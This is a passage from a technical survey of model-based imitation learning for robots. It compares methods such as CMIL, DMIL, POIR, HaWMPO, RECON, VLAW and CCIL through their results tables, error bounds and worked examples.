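Kolev and colleagues tested CMIL with 10 to 20 demonstrations per task. In one task, a simulated robot arm opened a microwave, moved a kettle, turned on a light and opened a cabinet, over about 250 steps. In the other, a robot hand rotated two balls, a task V-MAIL had also performed poorly on. CMIL came close to the expert's performance on both tasks after about 250,000 real steps and was the only method to solve the ball task. V-MAIL and a method without a model also learned the kitchen task, but more slowly and less steadily.

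The experiment does not isolate the penalty's effect. CMIL also began with a cloned policy, kept a cloning loss during training, and added noise to the discriminator's inputs, which Kolev and colleagues describe as integral to its success. V-MAIL used its default settings. CMIL's results were not very sensitive to $\alpha$, which makes $\alpha$ easier to set but leaves open how much the penalty contributed. Every method had the same demonstrations, so the tests are better evidence about how much real interaction each method needs than about how many demonstrations it needs.

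### Letting a discriminator weight the rollouts

*Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces DMIL, a method for learning from demonstrations alone. DMIL trains both the policy and the model on the demonstrations, generates rollouts, and uses a discriminator $d$ to judge each simulated step. A step can be unsuitable because the policy chose a poor action or because the model predicted the wrong next state. To detect both problems, $d$ receives the state, the action, and the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the action and the model gives to the next state.

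The policy and the model also train against the discriminator, as in GAIL. Zhang and colleagues derive extra loss terms that turn this adversarial training into ordinary supervised learning. The policy learns from simulated steps as if they were demonstrations, each weighted by $1/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the estimated probability that the step is real. The weight is 10 when $d=0.9$ and 1.1 when $d=0.1$. It never falls below 1, so steps that look unrealistic still affect the policy, though much less than those that look real.

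The main tests used random samples from a large set of expert recordings. With 2% of the Hopper data, which is still 20,000 steps, the results on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level were:

| Robot | Cloning | Cloning on demonstrations and unweighted rollouts | The same, after pretraining | DMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 54 | 62 | 88 | 109 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 21 | 57 | 77 |
| Walker2d | 58 | 61 | 87 | 106 |

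Just adding rollouts to the data barely helped. Pretraining the policy and the model before generating rollouts helped much more, and the discriminator added about 20 points. With all the data, the pretrained baseline did as well as DMIL on Hopper and Walker2d. No method learned from interaction with the real environment, so these results are evidence that rollouts can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, at least compared with behavioral cloning. But the model learned only from expert steps, so its rollouts probably help more by filling gaps between expert states than by teaching the policy to recover from mistakes.

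DMIL's advantage mostly disappeared on three tasks in which a simulated hand copied human demonstrations. It scored 68 at turning a pen, about the same as the pretrained baseline. It scored only 2 at using a hammer and 6 at opening a door, but no other method reached 2 on either task.

DMIL also worked on a physical two-wheeled balancing robot. Trained on 50 seconds of human control, recorded 200 times a second, its policy kept the robot upright for more than 30 seconds, with slight drift. Under the other policies, the robot soon fell over or ran forward. The robot's state has only four numbers (its tilt, its position and the speed of each), so its dynamics are much easier to learn than those of a hand.

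### Planning a way back to familiar states

A pessimistic policy can still end up somewhere unfamiliar, because of a gust of wind or an unusual starting position. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, use the model at that moment to find a way back. Their method, POIR, adds random variation to the actions of a cloned policy to produce 4,000 candidate sequences of five steps. It runs each sequence in the model and adds up a reward for staying near the demonstrations:

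$$r(s)=-\min_{s_e\in\mathcal D_e}\|s-s_e\|.$$

Like IQ-MPC, POIR takes only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again from the state it reaches.

This reward is as high for the first state of a demonstration as for the last, so the robot can maximize it without finishing the task. The cloned policy has to move the robot toward completion, which probably explains why POIR never succeeded without that policy.

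Cideron and colleagues used 200 human demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin and fitting a nut over a rod. They varied the arm's starting position more than the demonstrations did. On the can task, POIR succeeded 20 to 30 percentage points more often than an ensemble of cloned policies when the starting position varied five times as much as in the demonstrations. After a failed grasp, a cloned policy typically carried on as if it held the can. POIR could try again, since an empty gripper on its way to the bin is unlike any state in the demonstrations.

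POIR can also improve its model with new experience. After 500,000 real steps, and with 20 times the original variation, its success rates on the cube and can tasks were about 50 percentage points higher than those of the cloned policies. Cloning cannot use those extra steps, so DAC, an adversarial method that also practised in the simulator, is a fairer comparison. On the can task, POIR succeeded nearly 60% of the time and DAC 20%. Cideron and colleagues did not test POIR on a physical robot.

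Two versions of POIR used ensemble disagreement instead of distance as the reward. When the model learned from new experience, the version that used the model's disagreement calculated the reward with a frozen copy trained only on the demonstrations. Low disagreement means that the model has enough data, which is a sign of expert behaviour only if all the data came from the expert. Without the frozen copy, the networks could learn to make similar predictions about failed grasps, and the reward would treat those grasps as expert behaviour. After the extra practice, the distance reward worked best.

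### Discounting hallucinated video

Video models can produce convincing images of events that would not happen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to recognise these hallucinations. They run the video model on recorded actions, compare each eight-frame clip with what really happened, and score the difference in appearance, depth, motion and image quality. The network learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the actions and earlier images, so it can also judge clips for which no real recording exists. Training then reduces the reward:

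$$\hat R=(1-\alpha h)R,$$

where $h$ is the hallucination score, from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $h=0.5$, a simulated success keeps 85% of its reward. With $\alpha=1$ it keeps half.

Unlike ensemble disagreement, this score comes from errors the model actually made, so it can include mistakes that several networks would share. It is still least reliable for actions unlike the recorded ones. The formula also discounts only rewards. If the video model wrongly shows a cup slipping from the gripper, the reward is already zero, so the discount changes nothing and training discourages a good action at full strength.

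To check the hallucination score, people labelled 50 clips. Given one clip that was hallucinated and one that was not, the network gave the hallucinated clip the higher score about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality ranked the pair correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so sharp pictures are not evidence of correct physics.

HaWMPO adds this score to WoVR's video model and starts from a policy cloned from one demonstration per task. Chen and colleagues left out WoVR's later updates to the video model and trained every policy for 200 rounds. The table gives success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks.

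| Training | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| Practice without the hallucination score | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO, $\alpha=0.3$ | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement over cloning came from simulated practice, and the hallucination score added 2.8 points on average. The score's benefit was clear only on the Spatial tasks. On the Object tasks, HaWMPO was behind after 120 rounds and ahead after 200. On the Goal tasks, the score made the result slightly worse, but raising $\alpha$ to 1 lifted success to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more severe hallucinations in the Goal rollouts. On the other two groups, $\alpha=1$ did worse than 0.3, probably because it discarded rollouts that were still useful despite some visual errors. The weakest setting, 0.1, improved slowest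 in every group. As with MILO's penalty weights, the researchers found the best strength only after testing each policy.

HaWMPO also had the most successes on a physical G1 humanoid robot. It succeeded in 32 of 40 trials of putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the cloned policy. The difference of three successes between HaWMPO and WoVR could easily be due to chance.

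## Choosing which real data to collect

Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties limit the harm from a model's errors, but the errors remain until the model gets better data. The learner can take only a limited number of real steps, so it matters which ones it takes. Demonstrations contain few failures or recoveries, which can make a model trained on them too optimistic, and a cautious policy will not collect the missing examples.

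### What a model learns from successes alone

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this over-optimism on a physical robot arm. They chose 50 clips of the arm handling an object, 30 successes and 20 failures, and replayed the recorded actions in a video world model. After extra training on expert demonstrations, the model correctly predicted 28 of the 30 successes but also predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. A version also trained on the policy's own attempts predicted success in only one of the failures, though it missed four successes instead of two.

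False successes are most harmful when the policy is weak. Before any practice, the policy in these experiments drew a circle on a whiteboard in 22% of attempts. If the error rates for clips also applied to whole attempts, about 68% of the successes in the first model would be false, compared with 17% in the second.

Like Dyna-Think's failed runs, a robot's failed attempts can still show a model what each action did. Cloning cannot use them this way because the policy copies the failures. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) tested this on PushT, a task of pushing a block to a target, by adding 8,000 attempts that used noisy actions and missed the goal to the training data. The cloned policy's success rate fell from 15.1% to 13.6%, while that of the best policy trained in a world model rose from 20.5% to 22.5%. Both changes are small but in the expected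 directions.

A team needs to count the successes a model fails to predict as well as those it predicts wrongly, because a model that always predicted failure would show no optimism but would be useless. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on a policy's recent failures cut a robot model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower values to actions that succeed.

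The learner may never collect the missing data in normal operation. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen and colleagues compare how often a policy visits states in normal operation with how often it visits them after a disturbance. The ratio works like Park and Yang's coverage factor. If a car spends 0.1% of its normal steps near the edge of the road, but 20% of its steps there after a gust of wind, the model's average error after the gust could be 200 times its normal error. If the car never goes near the edge in normal driving, the model's accuracy there doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate during recovery.

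### Fitting the model on two kinds of states

An older result explains what the training data should contain. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea behind DAgger to the model instead of the policy. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Collect new transitions, half from a fixed source of useful states, such as the expert's, and half by running the current policy.
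2. Fit the model to all the transitions collected so far.
3. Find the best policy in the new model, using a known cost for each action.

Two kinds of model error can make the resulting policy worse than the expert. The model may make the learner's policy look better than it is, or make the expert's look worse. Applying the simulation bound to each policy gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}[e]+\mathbb E_{\rho_E}[e]\Big),$$

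where $J$ is a policy's real total cost, $C$ is the range of the cost at each step, and $e$ is the total variation distance between the real and predicted next states. The formula assumes that $\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The sum in brackets is exactly twice the model's average error on an equal mixture of learner and expert data. Fitting the model to that mixture therefore reduces the quantity that matters. Each new model produces a new policy with different visits, so the full guarantee concerns the average over many rounds.

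With expert data alone, the learner's term can be much larger than the training error, and model exploitation tends to make it larger still.

The expert's half of the data matters as well, because if the model wrongly predicts that the expert's route fails, the learner will never try that route and its own data will never correct the prediction. Ross and Bagnell tested this with a simulated helicopter, comparing their method with an earlier one that used expert data only in the first round. One test had 50 rounds of 100 transitions, so expert data made up 2% of the earlier method's final dataset. The earlier method improved at first and then levelled off.

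In the same tests, fitting the model once to data from a fixed source worked well at hovering for only one of the three sources. The mixed method worked with all three, and eventually hovered better than the expert controller. It also learned to circle with the nose pointing inwards. All the candidate models were linear, and none could represent the helicopter exactly. Unlike MB-AIL's guarantee, the mixed method's guarantee does not require a perfect model among the candidates. It does require one that fits the mixed data well, and a team that cannot find one knows it needs a better class of models.

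*The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song et al., 2023) added the mixture to MBPO. In every round, the useful data came from the same set of 10,000 recorded steps, or 50,000 for a humanoid. A team could reuse a fixed set of demonstrations in the same way, without asking the expert for more. On simulated robots, the mixed version needed fewer real steps than standard MBPO. But standard MBPO started with 10,000 random steps, so the comparison measures the value of good recordings as well as mixing.

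Fitting a model by average error can select the wrong one because, as the gravel example showed, a low average can hide a decisive mistake. A model that is wrong only at a decisive first junction would have a lower average error than one that is right there but wrong everywhere else. Vemula and colleagues propose comparing the values of the predicted and real next states, which gives the junction more weight. This is practical mainly in small or linear problems, where a program can calculate those values exactly. In larger problems, collecting more data around decisive moments is a cruder way to get a similar effect.

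Both papers assume a known cost function. An imitation learner has to use a discriminator or another learned reward instead, and these bounds do not account for errors in that reward.

### RECON: exploring where recovery is possible

An equal mixture still leaves out states that neither the expert nor the current policy visits. Chen and colleagues designed RECON, an extension of CMIL, to collect some of them. Its *main policy* keeps CMIL's cautious objective. A second policy, the *explorer*, looks for uncertain states from which the main policy can still return to expert-like behaviour. The two policies share a world model, a discriminator and a store of real data, and both work from camera images.

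Inside the model, their rewards differ mainly in the sign of the uncertainty term:

$$r_{\text{main}}=D-\alpha U,\qquad r_{\text{explorer}}=D+\beta\,U\,G.$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's score for resembling the expert, $U$ is ensemble disagreement, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10. The *recoverability score* $G$ lies between 0 and 1. RECON calculates it in three steps:

1. The explorer acts in the model for 15 steps, starting from a recorded state.
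2. The main policy takes over at the final state and acts for five more simulated steps.
3. RECON compares the discriminator's score at each of the last three steps with $\delta$, a running average of the main policy's scores, and keeps the best result:
$$G=\max_{h=3,4,5}\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-(D_h-\delta)/0.05}}.$$

Suppose $\delta=0.5$. Then $G$ is 0.88 if the best of the last three scores is 0.6, and 0.12 if it is 0.4. An explorer step with $D=0.4$ and $U=0.05$ earns 0.84 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, while the main policy would earn −0.1 for the same step. On a road, the explorer would get a large bonus for drifting towards the edge if the main policy could straighten the car, and a small one for driving into a field, however unfamiliar the field was.

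One problem is that the score relies on the model to predict a recovery from a state it has little data on. If the model wrongly predicts that the car will recover, the explorer goes to that state and the real outcome corrects the model. But a wrong prediction that the car cannot recover shrinks the bonus, so the error may last. The researchers found a strong correlation between predicted and real recoveries, and on one maze task the predictions improved when the main policy's simulated run was longer.

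In the real environment, the two policies take turns within each episode. RECON divides a 500-step episode into 15 segments and gives the explorer 10 consecutive steps at a random point in each, so the explorer takes 150 steps and the main policy takes 350. The main policy resumes after each set of the explorer's steps, so the data also show whether it recovers. Only the main policy acts in the final tests.

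### What the tests of RECON found

The researchers compared RECON with CMIL on eight simulated tasks, using the same demonstrations and the same amount of real interaction. They tested the trained policies with random noise in the actions, with delays of one or two steps, and with a group of other disturbances such as sudden pushes, weakened actions and changes in mass or friction. The table gives CMIL's result first and RECON's second, averaged over three training runs. It reports total reward for Hopper and Walker, and success rates in per cent for the other tasks.

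| Task | Undisturbed | Noise | Delay | Other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 906 → 909 | 863 → 882 | 409 → 596 | 864 → 916 |
| Walker, running | 421 → 594 | 402 → 573 | 133 → 185 | 379 → 515 |
| Opening a drawer | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 95.0 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 92.6 |
| Closing a faucet | 30.0 → 70.0 | 15.0 → 75.0 | 5.0 → 85.0 | 15.6 → 66.1 |
| Pressing a handle | 75.0 → 70.0 | 67.5 → 77.5 | 80.0 → 80.0 | 77.8 → 86.1 |
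| Using a hammer | 0.0 → 2.5 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 8.3 → 26.3 | 10.0 → 3.9 |
| U-Maze | 40.0 → 45.0 | 31.7 → 38.3 | 36.7 → 44.2 | 32.5 → 38.3 |
| PointMaze | 41.3 → 100.0 | 42.0 → 99.0 | 30.3 → 100.0 | 16.0 → 47.0 |

RECON made a large difference on Walker, the faucet and PointMaze, with or without disturbances. In PointMaze, CMIL's policy often carried too much speed into a turn and hit the wall, and its data contained few examples of correcting the drift. RECON did better in 19 of the 24 disturbed comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. The paper lists the hammer among the tasks with especially pronounced gains, but success on it without disturbances was only 2.5%. RECON's policy also did better at the hammer and the faucet with a delay than without one. A delay should make a task harder, so chance probably explains some of the smaller differences in the table.

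Removing the recoverability score $G$ hurt later performance, most clearly on Walker and PointMaze, but not early learning. Without $G$, the explorer earned a bonus for any uncertain state. (The researchers halved $\beta$ to 5, because $G$ normally reduces the bonus.) This explorer reduced the model's uncertainty about the main policy's states more slowly than a learner that collected data with no uncertainty bonus. Random exploration improved the model in general but spent too few steps near the task.

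It is less clear that RECON works by making the model more accurate. With RECON, the model's error in predicting 15 steps of expert recordings fell by 7% to 38% on six tasks and hardly changed on the hammer and U-Maze. But these changes do not match the changes in success. On the handle, the error fell by 24% but undisturbed success also fell, by 5 points, while on the faucet the error fell by only 7% and success more than doubled. Both policies start their simulated rollouts from stored real states, so the explorer's data also let the main policy practise from more unusual positions. Training the model on all the data but starting the main policy's rollouts only from states that the main policy had reached itself would separate the two effects.

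All these tests took place in simulators. On a real road, a policy that spends 30% of its time seeking uncertainty would need close supervision. The recoverability score does not measure danger, since a car can return to expert-like driving after nearly hitting someone.

### VLAW: using a robot's real failures

A robot policy that often fails does not need an explorer to find failures. VLAW uses them to improve the world model, then uses the model to improve the policy. It starts from $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pretrained vision-language-action model. Guo and colleagues first trained this policy on 25 demonstrations for each of five types of task. They then carried out two rounds of the following steps:

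1. Run the policy 50 times on the real robot for each task type, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
2. Train the world model on all the attempts so far, along with the large collection of robot recordings from which it first learned.
3. Run the policy in the model to generate 500 simulated attempts for each task type.
4. Use a vision-language model to judge each simulated attempt, and keep those it classes as successes.
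5. Train the policy by supervised learning on the successful real and simulated attempts, as if they were demonstrations.

Supervised learning suits $\pi_{0.5}$ because many reinforcement-learning methods need explicit action probabilities, which the policy does not give. The simulated attempts start from recorded real images, so the policy can try the same situation many times. In one real attempt, the arm failed to grasp a scoop. Some simulated attempts from the same starting image succeeded, and these gave the policy examples of how to grasp it.

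The tasks involve frequent contact or soft objects, which are hard to model. The main comparison is with filtered cloning, which trains the policy only on the successful real attempts. The table gives success rates from 50 real attempts per task type, after two rounds for filtered cloning and VLAW.

| Task type | Base policy | Filtered cloning | VLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 88% | 92% |
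| Wiping marks off a whiteboard | 46% | 76% | 86% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks into a bowl | 44% | 74% | 92% |
| Drawing a circle | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 39.2 percentage points over the base policy, but the detailed results give 40.8. The paper attributes 11.6 points to simulated data, based on the difference between VLAW and filtered cloning with the same number of real attempts. Filtered cloning gained the other 29.2 of the 40.8 points from real successes alone. The 11.6-point difference corresponds to 29 more successes in 250 attempts, too many to be luck in the test attempts, though the paper reports no repeated training runs. Scooping and drawing account for 20 of the 29 additional successes.

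The intermediate results show the saving in real interaction more directly. VLAW reached 74.4% after one round, while filtered cloning needed two rounds to reach 75.2%. Simulated practice therefore replaced about 50 real attempts per task type, half of filtered cloning's total. Both methods started from the same 25 demonstrations, so the experiment does not show a saving in demonstrations.

The results also cannot show how much the failures contributed, because the researchers did not train a policy in a model that had learned only from successful attempts. The clip test compares a model trained only on demonstrations with one also trained on the policy's attempts, which added data from familiar situations as well as failures. In a separate drawing test, halving the number of simulated attempts lowered success, as did leaving out the real successes.

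Collecting real attempts does not always correct a world model's over-optimism. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a reproduction of VLAW's procedure in which a policy failed to pick up a cup and empty it in a simulator, while the world model showed it lifting the cup and pouring. This single example does not show how often such errors remain.

### When the success judge is wrong

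Every simulated attempt that VLAW's judge accepts becomes a training example. If the judge accepts a failed attempt, supervised learning teaches the policy to copy every action in it. Rejecting a successful attempt does little harm by comparison, because the model can generate another, unless the judge keeps rejecting the same good technique.

Guo and colleagues compared the judge's answers with human labels on 40 attempts. When they simply asked it whether the task had succeeded, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so over a third of the accepted attempts were failures. On a harder task where only 22% of attempts succeeded, as with the base policy's drawing, about 70% of the accepted attempts would be failures if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

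The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this greatly reduced the number of false successes. The stricter rule is worth using even if it rejects many good examples. A judge that accepted only half of the successes and 5% of the failures would reduce the share of failures from 70% to about 26% in the drawing example.

Repeated rounds could make the judge's mistakes worse. The policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts, including failures it regularly labels as successes. VLAW trains the judge on real attempts only in the first round, so later policies may fail in ways those attempts did not include. People label the real attempts when they reset the robot, which offers some protection.

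Even a perfect judge could not catch errors in the world model's video. If the video shows a complete circle where the real pen would have slipped, the judge is right to call it a success. Selecting successful videos therefore also selects errors that make the policy look better than it is, as choosing the best of 20 actions did in the earlier example. VLAW needs to improve the judge and the world model separately.

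### Whether the learner needs its own data

VLAW and RECON both collect data with the policy they are training. Reusing another policy's recordings, failures included, would reduce the need for new data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reuse on 31 simulated tasks with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that trains its policy inside a learned model. An *active* agent collected a million steps with its own changing policy. A *passive* agent, with different random starting weights, learned from the active agent's complete recordings and never acted. A *tandem* agent received the same data in the same order the active agent had used it.

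The two offline agents often did worse than the active agent, although their data contained all of its failures. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The states on its final path appeared in the data a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. Different starting weights had produced different policies, which led the offline agents to states that the active agent had seldom visited. Neither offline agent could collect the data that would have corrected its model there.

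In another test, the tandem agent had an exact copy of the active agent's model at every stage of training. It still did much worse than the active agent on a task with a four-legged robot, though only slightly worse on a hopping task. A model that works well for one policy can therefore work poorly for another, which is consistent with Kieto's finding that the game model improved after training on the policy's recent games.

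Training only on the later half of the recordings, as a stand-in for expert data, gave even worse results than training on all of them. This supports the claim that successful behaviour alone makes poor training data for a model. But these agents were trained to maximise a reward, and imitation learning pushes a policy more strongly to stay near the demonstrations. DITTO's policies matched the expert in Atari games without any new steps, so the drop in performance from using offline data may be smaller in imitation, though the comparison did not test this.

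The researchers let the passive agent collect 2,000 steps of its own data after every 20,000 steps of training, which came to 10% of the original dataset. With this data, it largely matched the active agent's performance. Recordings from an agent that sought uncertain states also helped, but on hard tasks, such as making the four-legged robot run, exploration without any task reward gave much worse results than ordinary data. Giving equal weight to exploration and the task worked better there. In RECON's ablation, exploring for uncertainty alone also hurt later performance.

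The 10% is a share of a million recorded steps, so it still means 100,000 real steps. It can't be compared with the explorer's 30% in RECON, which is a share of new interaction, or with Ross and Bagnell's half, which is a share of the model's training data. A team with few recordings may need a much larger proportion of new data.

An adaptive schedule appears to add less data than the fixed one, but checking when to collect it can take many more real steps. Every 5,000 training steps, the researchers ran the passive agent for four episodes and compared the model's error on them with its error on the stored data. If the error on the new episodes was more than 1.35 times as large, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This added an average of 5.67% to the dataset, not counting the episodes used for checking. A million training steps involve 200 checks, or 800 episodes. If each episode lasts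 1,000 steps, the checks alone take 800,000 real steps, eight times as many as the fixed schedule collects. On a physical robot, the fixed schedule would take less time, unless the team checked much less often and added the checking episodes to the training data.

When collecting the policy's own attempts is too expensive, a team can look for recordings that resemble them. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines failures from two sources for a robot world model. Noisy controls, random object positions and scripted errors in a simulator produce obvious mistakes, such as knocking things over. Half-trained versions of the policy produce near misses, such as letting go of an object slightly too early. The near misses are probably closer to what the finished policy will do, and a team that saves copies of its policy during training can generate them without further demonstrations.

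## Generating corrective examples around the demonstrations

A program can also use the learned model to generate extra labelled examples near the demonstrations. The learner then trains by behavioural cloning on both the demonstrations and these examples, without practising in the model. Like the expert's labels in DAgger, the extra examples show how to recover from small mistakes, but no expert has to provide them.

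### One correction, step by step

Suppose an expert takes a bend with the wheel 5 degrees to the left. To keep the example simple, let the state be just the car's distance from the expert's path. According to the learned model, each extra degree to the left moves the car 10 centimetres further left by the next step. A program can make a corrective example as follows:

1. Take a recorded state and place the car 20 centimetres to the right of it.
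2. Find an action that returns the car to the path. The model gives two extra degrees, so the wheel should be at 7 degrees.
3. Check the result, and discard the example if the model may be unreliable there.
4. Add the new pair, "20 centimetres to the right, 7 degrees", to the training set.

Repeating this on both sides of the path gives the policy many recoveries that the expert never had to make.

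A small error in the model does little harm in this example. If each degree really moves the car 9 centimetres, the car ends up 2 centimetres from the path, which is still a good correction. From 3 metres away, the same calculation gives 35 degrees and misses by 30 centimetres, even if the model is equally accurate for such a sharp turn. It is probably less accurate, because the recordings contain no turns like that. The model therefore has to be accurate only near the demonstrations.

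Two further features limit the harm from model error. Each label depends on a single model prediction, so errors cannot build up as they do in a rollout. Training also never searches for actions that score well in the model, and it is through that search that policies come to exploit the model's errors. The policy still learns a wrong action when a label is wrong.

### How smoothness limits the error of a label

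*CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains the model on the demonstrations alone. Because the demonstrations contain no recoveries, it relies on *local smoothness*, meaning that a small change in the state or action causes only a small change in what happens next.

Let $f(s,a)$ be the real change in the state over one step. Near a recorded state $s^*$, where the expert took action $a^*$, smoothness means that

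$$\|f(s,a^*)-f(s^*,a^*)\|\le K\,\|s-s^*\|$$

for some constant $K$. If $K=0.1$, starting 10 centimetres further to the right changes the car's movement over the next step by at most 1 centimetre.

CCIL has two ways of making labels. One looks for a state $s^G$ from which the expert's action would lead to $s^*$:

$$s^G+\hat f(s^G,a^*)=s^*,$$

where $\hat f$ is the learned model. The pair $(s^G,a^*)$ becomes a new example. The other changes the expert's action slightly and looks for a starting state from which the changed action leads to the expert's next state.

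The error of the first kind of label has three parts. Write $d$ for the distance between $s^G$ and $s^*$, and $\hat K$ for the model's own smoothness constant:

- The real movement at $s^G$ differs from the real movement at $s^*$ by at most $Kd$.
- At $s^*$, which is in the training data, the real and predicted movements differ by at most the model's error there, $\epsilon$.
- The predicted movement at $s^*$ differs from the predicted movement at $s^G$ by at most $\hat Kd$.

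Adding them gives

$$\|f(s^G,a^*)-\hat f(s^G,a^*)\|\le\epsilon+(K+\hat K)\,d.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 centimetres and both constants are 0.1, a label 5 centimetres from the recorded state is wrong by at most 1.1 centimetres. At 50 centimetres, the bound is 10.1 centimetres. The bound applies to a single label and does not guarantee that the finished policy performs well. On a pendulum, whose real motion can be calculated exactly, Ke and colleagues measured an average label error of 0.024, compared with a theoretical bound of about 0.065.

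CCIL keeps $\hat K$ small by penalizing the model during training wherever its predictions change too quickly, and keeps $d$ small by discarding labels too far from the expert's state. But labels very close to the demonstrations may do little to improve the policy. When the expert moves steadily, $s^G$ almost coincides with the previous recorded state, where the expert took nearly the same action.

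### What the labels add to cloning

Ke and colleagues tested CCIL with random noise in the sensors and actions. The table compares CCIL with ordinary cloning and with a version of cloning that adds noise to the recorded states but keeps the expert's actions. This noisy version requires no model. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with noisy states | CCIL |
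|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,984 | 1,564 | 2,631 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1,923 | 2,893 | 3,538 |
| Ant | 10 | 2,965 | 3,777 | 3,338 |
| HalfCheetah | 50 | 8,309 | 8,469 | 8,757 |
| Pulling a coffee mug | 50 | 3,553 | 3,073 | 4,168 |
| Pressing a button | 50 | 3,693 | 3,663 | 3,775 |
| Pushing a coffee mug | 50 | 1,288 | 2,551 | 2,484 |
| Closing a drawer | 50 | 3,247 | 4,227 | 4,145 |

CCIL has a higher average than ordinary cloning on all eight tasks, but it beats cloning with added noise on only five. Adding noise takes a few lines of code, so it is worth trying before training a model. MILO scored only 567 on Hopper, but in this comparison it had to train its model on the demonstrations, without the large set of other recordings it was designed to use.

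A later test separates skill from robustness. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, ran CCIL and cloning at four levels of sensor noise, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. Without noise, the two scored within about one point of each other on every robot. With a noise level of 0.1, the scores were:

| Robot | Cloning | CCIL | RAIL |
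|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 36 | 73 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 70 | 74 |
| Walker2d | 21 | 55 | 70 |
| Ant | 22 | 30 | 49 |

The corrective labels made the policy much less sensitive to disturbances but no better at the undisturbed task, where cloning already did well. Yoon and Seo's own method, RAIL, adds real recordings of less skilled behaviour instead of generating labels with a model, and gives more weight to the steps that look expert. RAIL beat CCIL in 11 of the 12 comparisons with noise. A team that already has such recordings may therefore gain more from using them than from generating labels, though it would be useful for researchers who did not design RAIL to repeat the result.

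### Labels near contacts

The dynamics are not smooth when objects touch. A gripper that closes a millimetre too high may miss a coin, so no small constant $K$ describes what happens there. Ke and colleagues studied this with a pendulum that bounces off a wall. CCIL still did better than cloning, but by less than on the ordinary pendulum. When they removed the smoothness penalty, the labels helped only slightly.

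*Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (Deshpande, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested CCIL on a physical robot that handles small objects with chopsticks. CCIL raised the success rate from 23% to 83% at grasping a 1-centimetre cube, from 58% to 72% at inserting a Lego gear, and from 17% to 48% at picking up a coin lying flat. The team recorded 500 demonstrations for the cube, 100 for the gear and 200 for the coin. When they trained policies on different amounts of data, the labels helped most when demonstrations were scarce. All three tasks depend on contact, but much of each task is smooth movement towards the object, where reliable labels are possible.

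They also changed how CCIL filters its labels. A fixed distance limit treats free movement and contact alike, so they kept a label only if

$$\|J_{\hat f}(s^*,a^*)\|\cdot\|s^G-s^*\|<\sigma.$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to small changes in its input, and $\sigma$ is a threshold. If the prediction is 20 times as sensitive, the displaced state has to be 20 times as close. To set $\sigma$, Deshpande and colleagues generated all the labels, calculated this product for each one, and kept a chosen fraction with the lowest values. They report that filtering by estimated error improved performance.

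The filter can fail when it matters most, such as during contact. It relies on the model's error on the recorded step being close to zero and on the real dynamics being about as smooth as the model's. But training pushes the model to be smooth, so it may blur a contact and appear insensitive where the real outcome changes abruptly. The model's error on the recorded steps should be unusually large there, so a team could measure that error directly and use it to discard labels that the sensitivity test would accept.

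### Working backwards from expert states

CCIL makes corrections one step long. A *backward model* can produce longer ones by predicting which state and action could have come before a given state. *Robust Imitation of a Few Demonstrations with a Backwards Model* (Park and Wong, 2022) uses one to widen the region from which a policy can get back to the demonstrations.

From each state in the demonstrations, the program samples a plausible previous action, alters it slightly so that the routes differ, and samples the state before it. It repeats this for a few steps. Played forwards, these steps form a short route that ends on the expert's path, with an action for every state along the way. Park and Wong then clone a policy from a mixture of demonstrations and generated routes, which is all the data their method needs.

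A backward model has to generate a range of answers because different pasts can lead to the same present. A car standing at a junction may have arrived quickly or slowly, from the left or from the right. The model learns only from routes the expert took, so it has little data on other ways of reaching the same place. It might generate a route that passes through a kerb, or one that would take a real car somewhere else. Short routes reduce this risk but cover less ground.

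In the earlier *Generative predecessor models for sample-efficient imitation learning*, Schroecker, Vecerik and Scholz (2019) trained a backward model on a few demonstrations and the learner's own interaction with the environment. The interaction data can show how states off the expert's path lead back to it, but collecting them takes real environment steps that Park and Wong's method saves.

### Synthetic camera views

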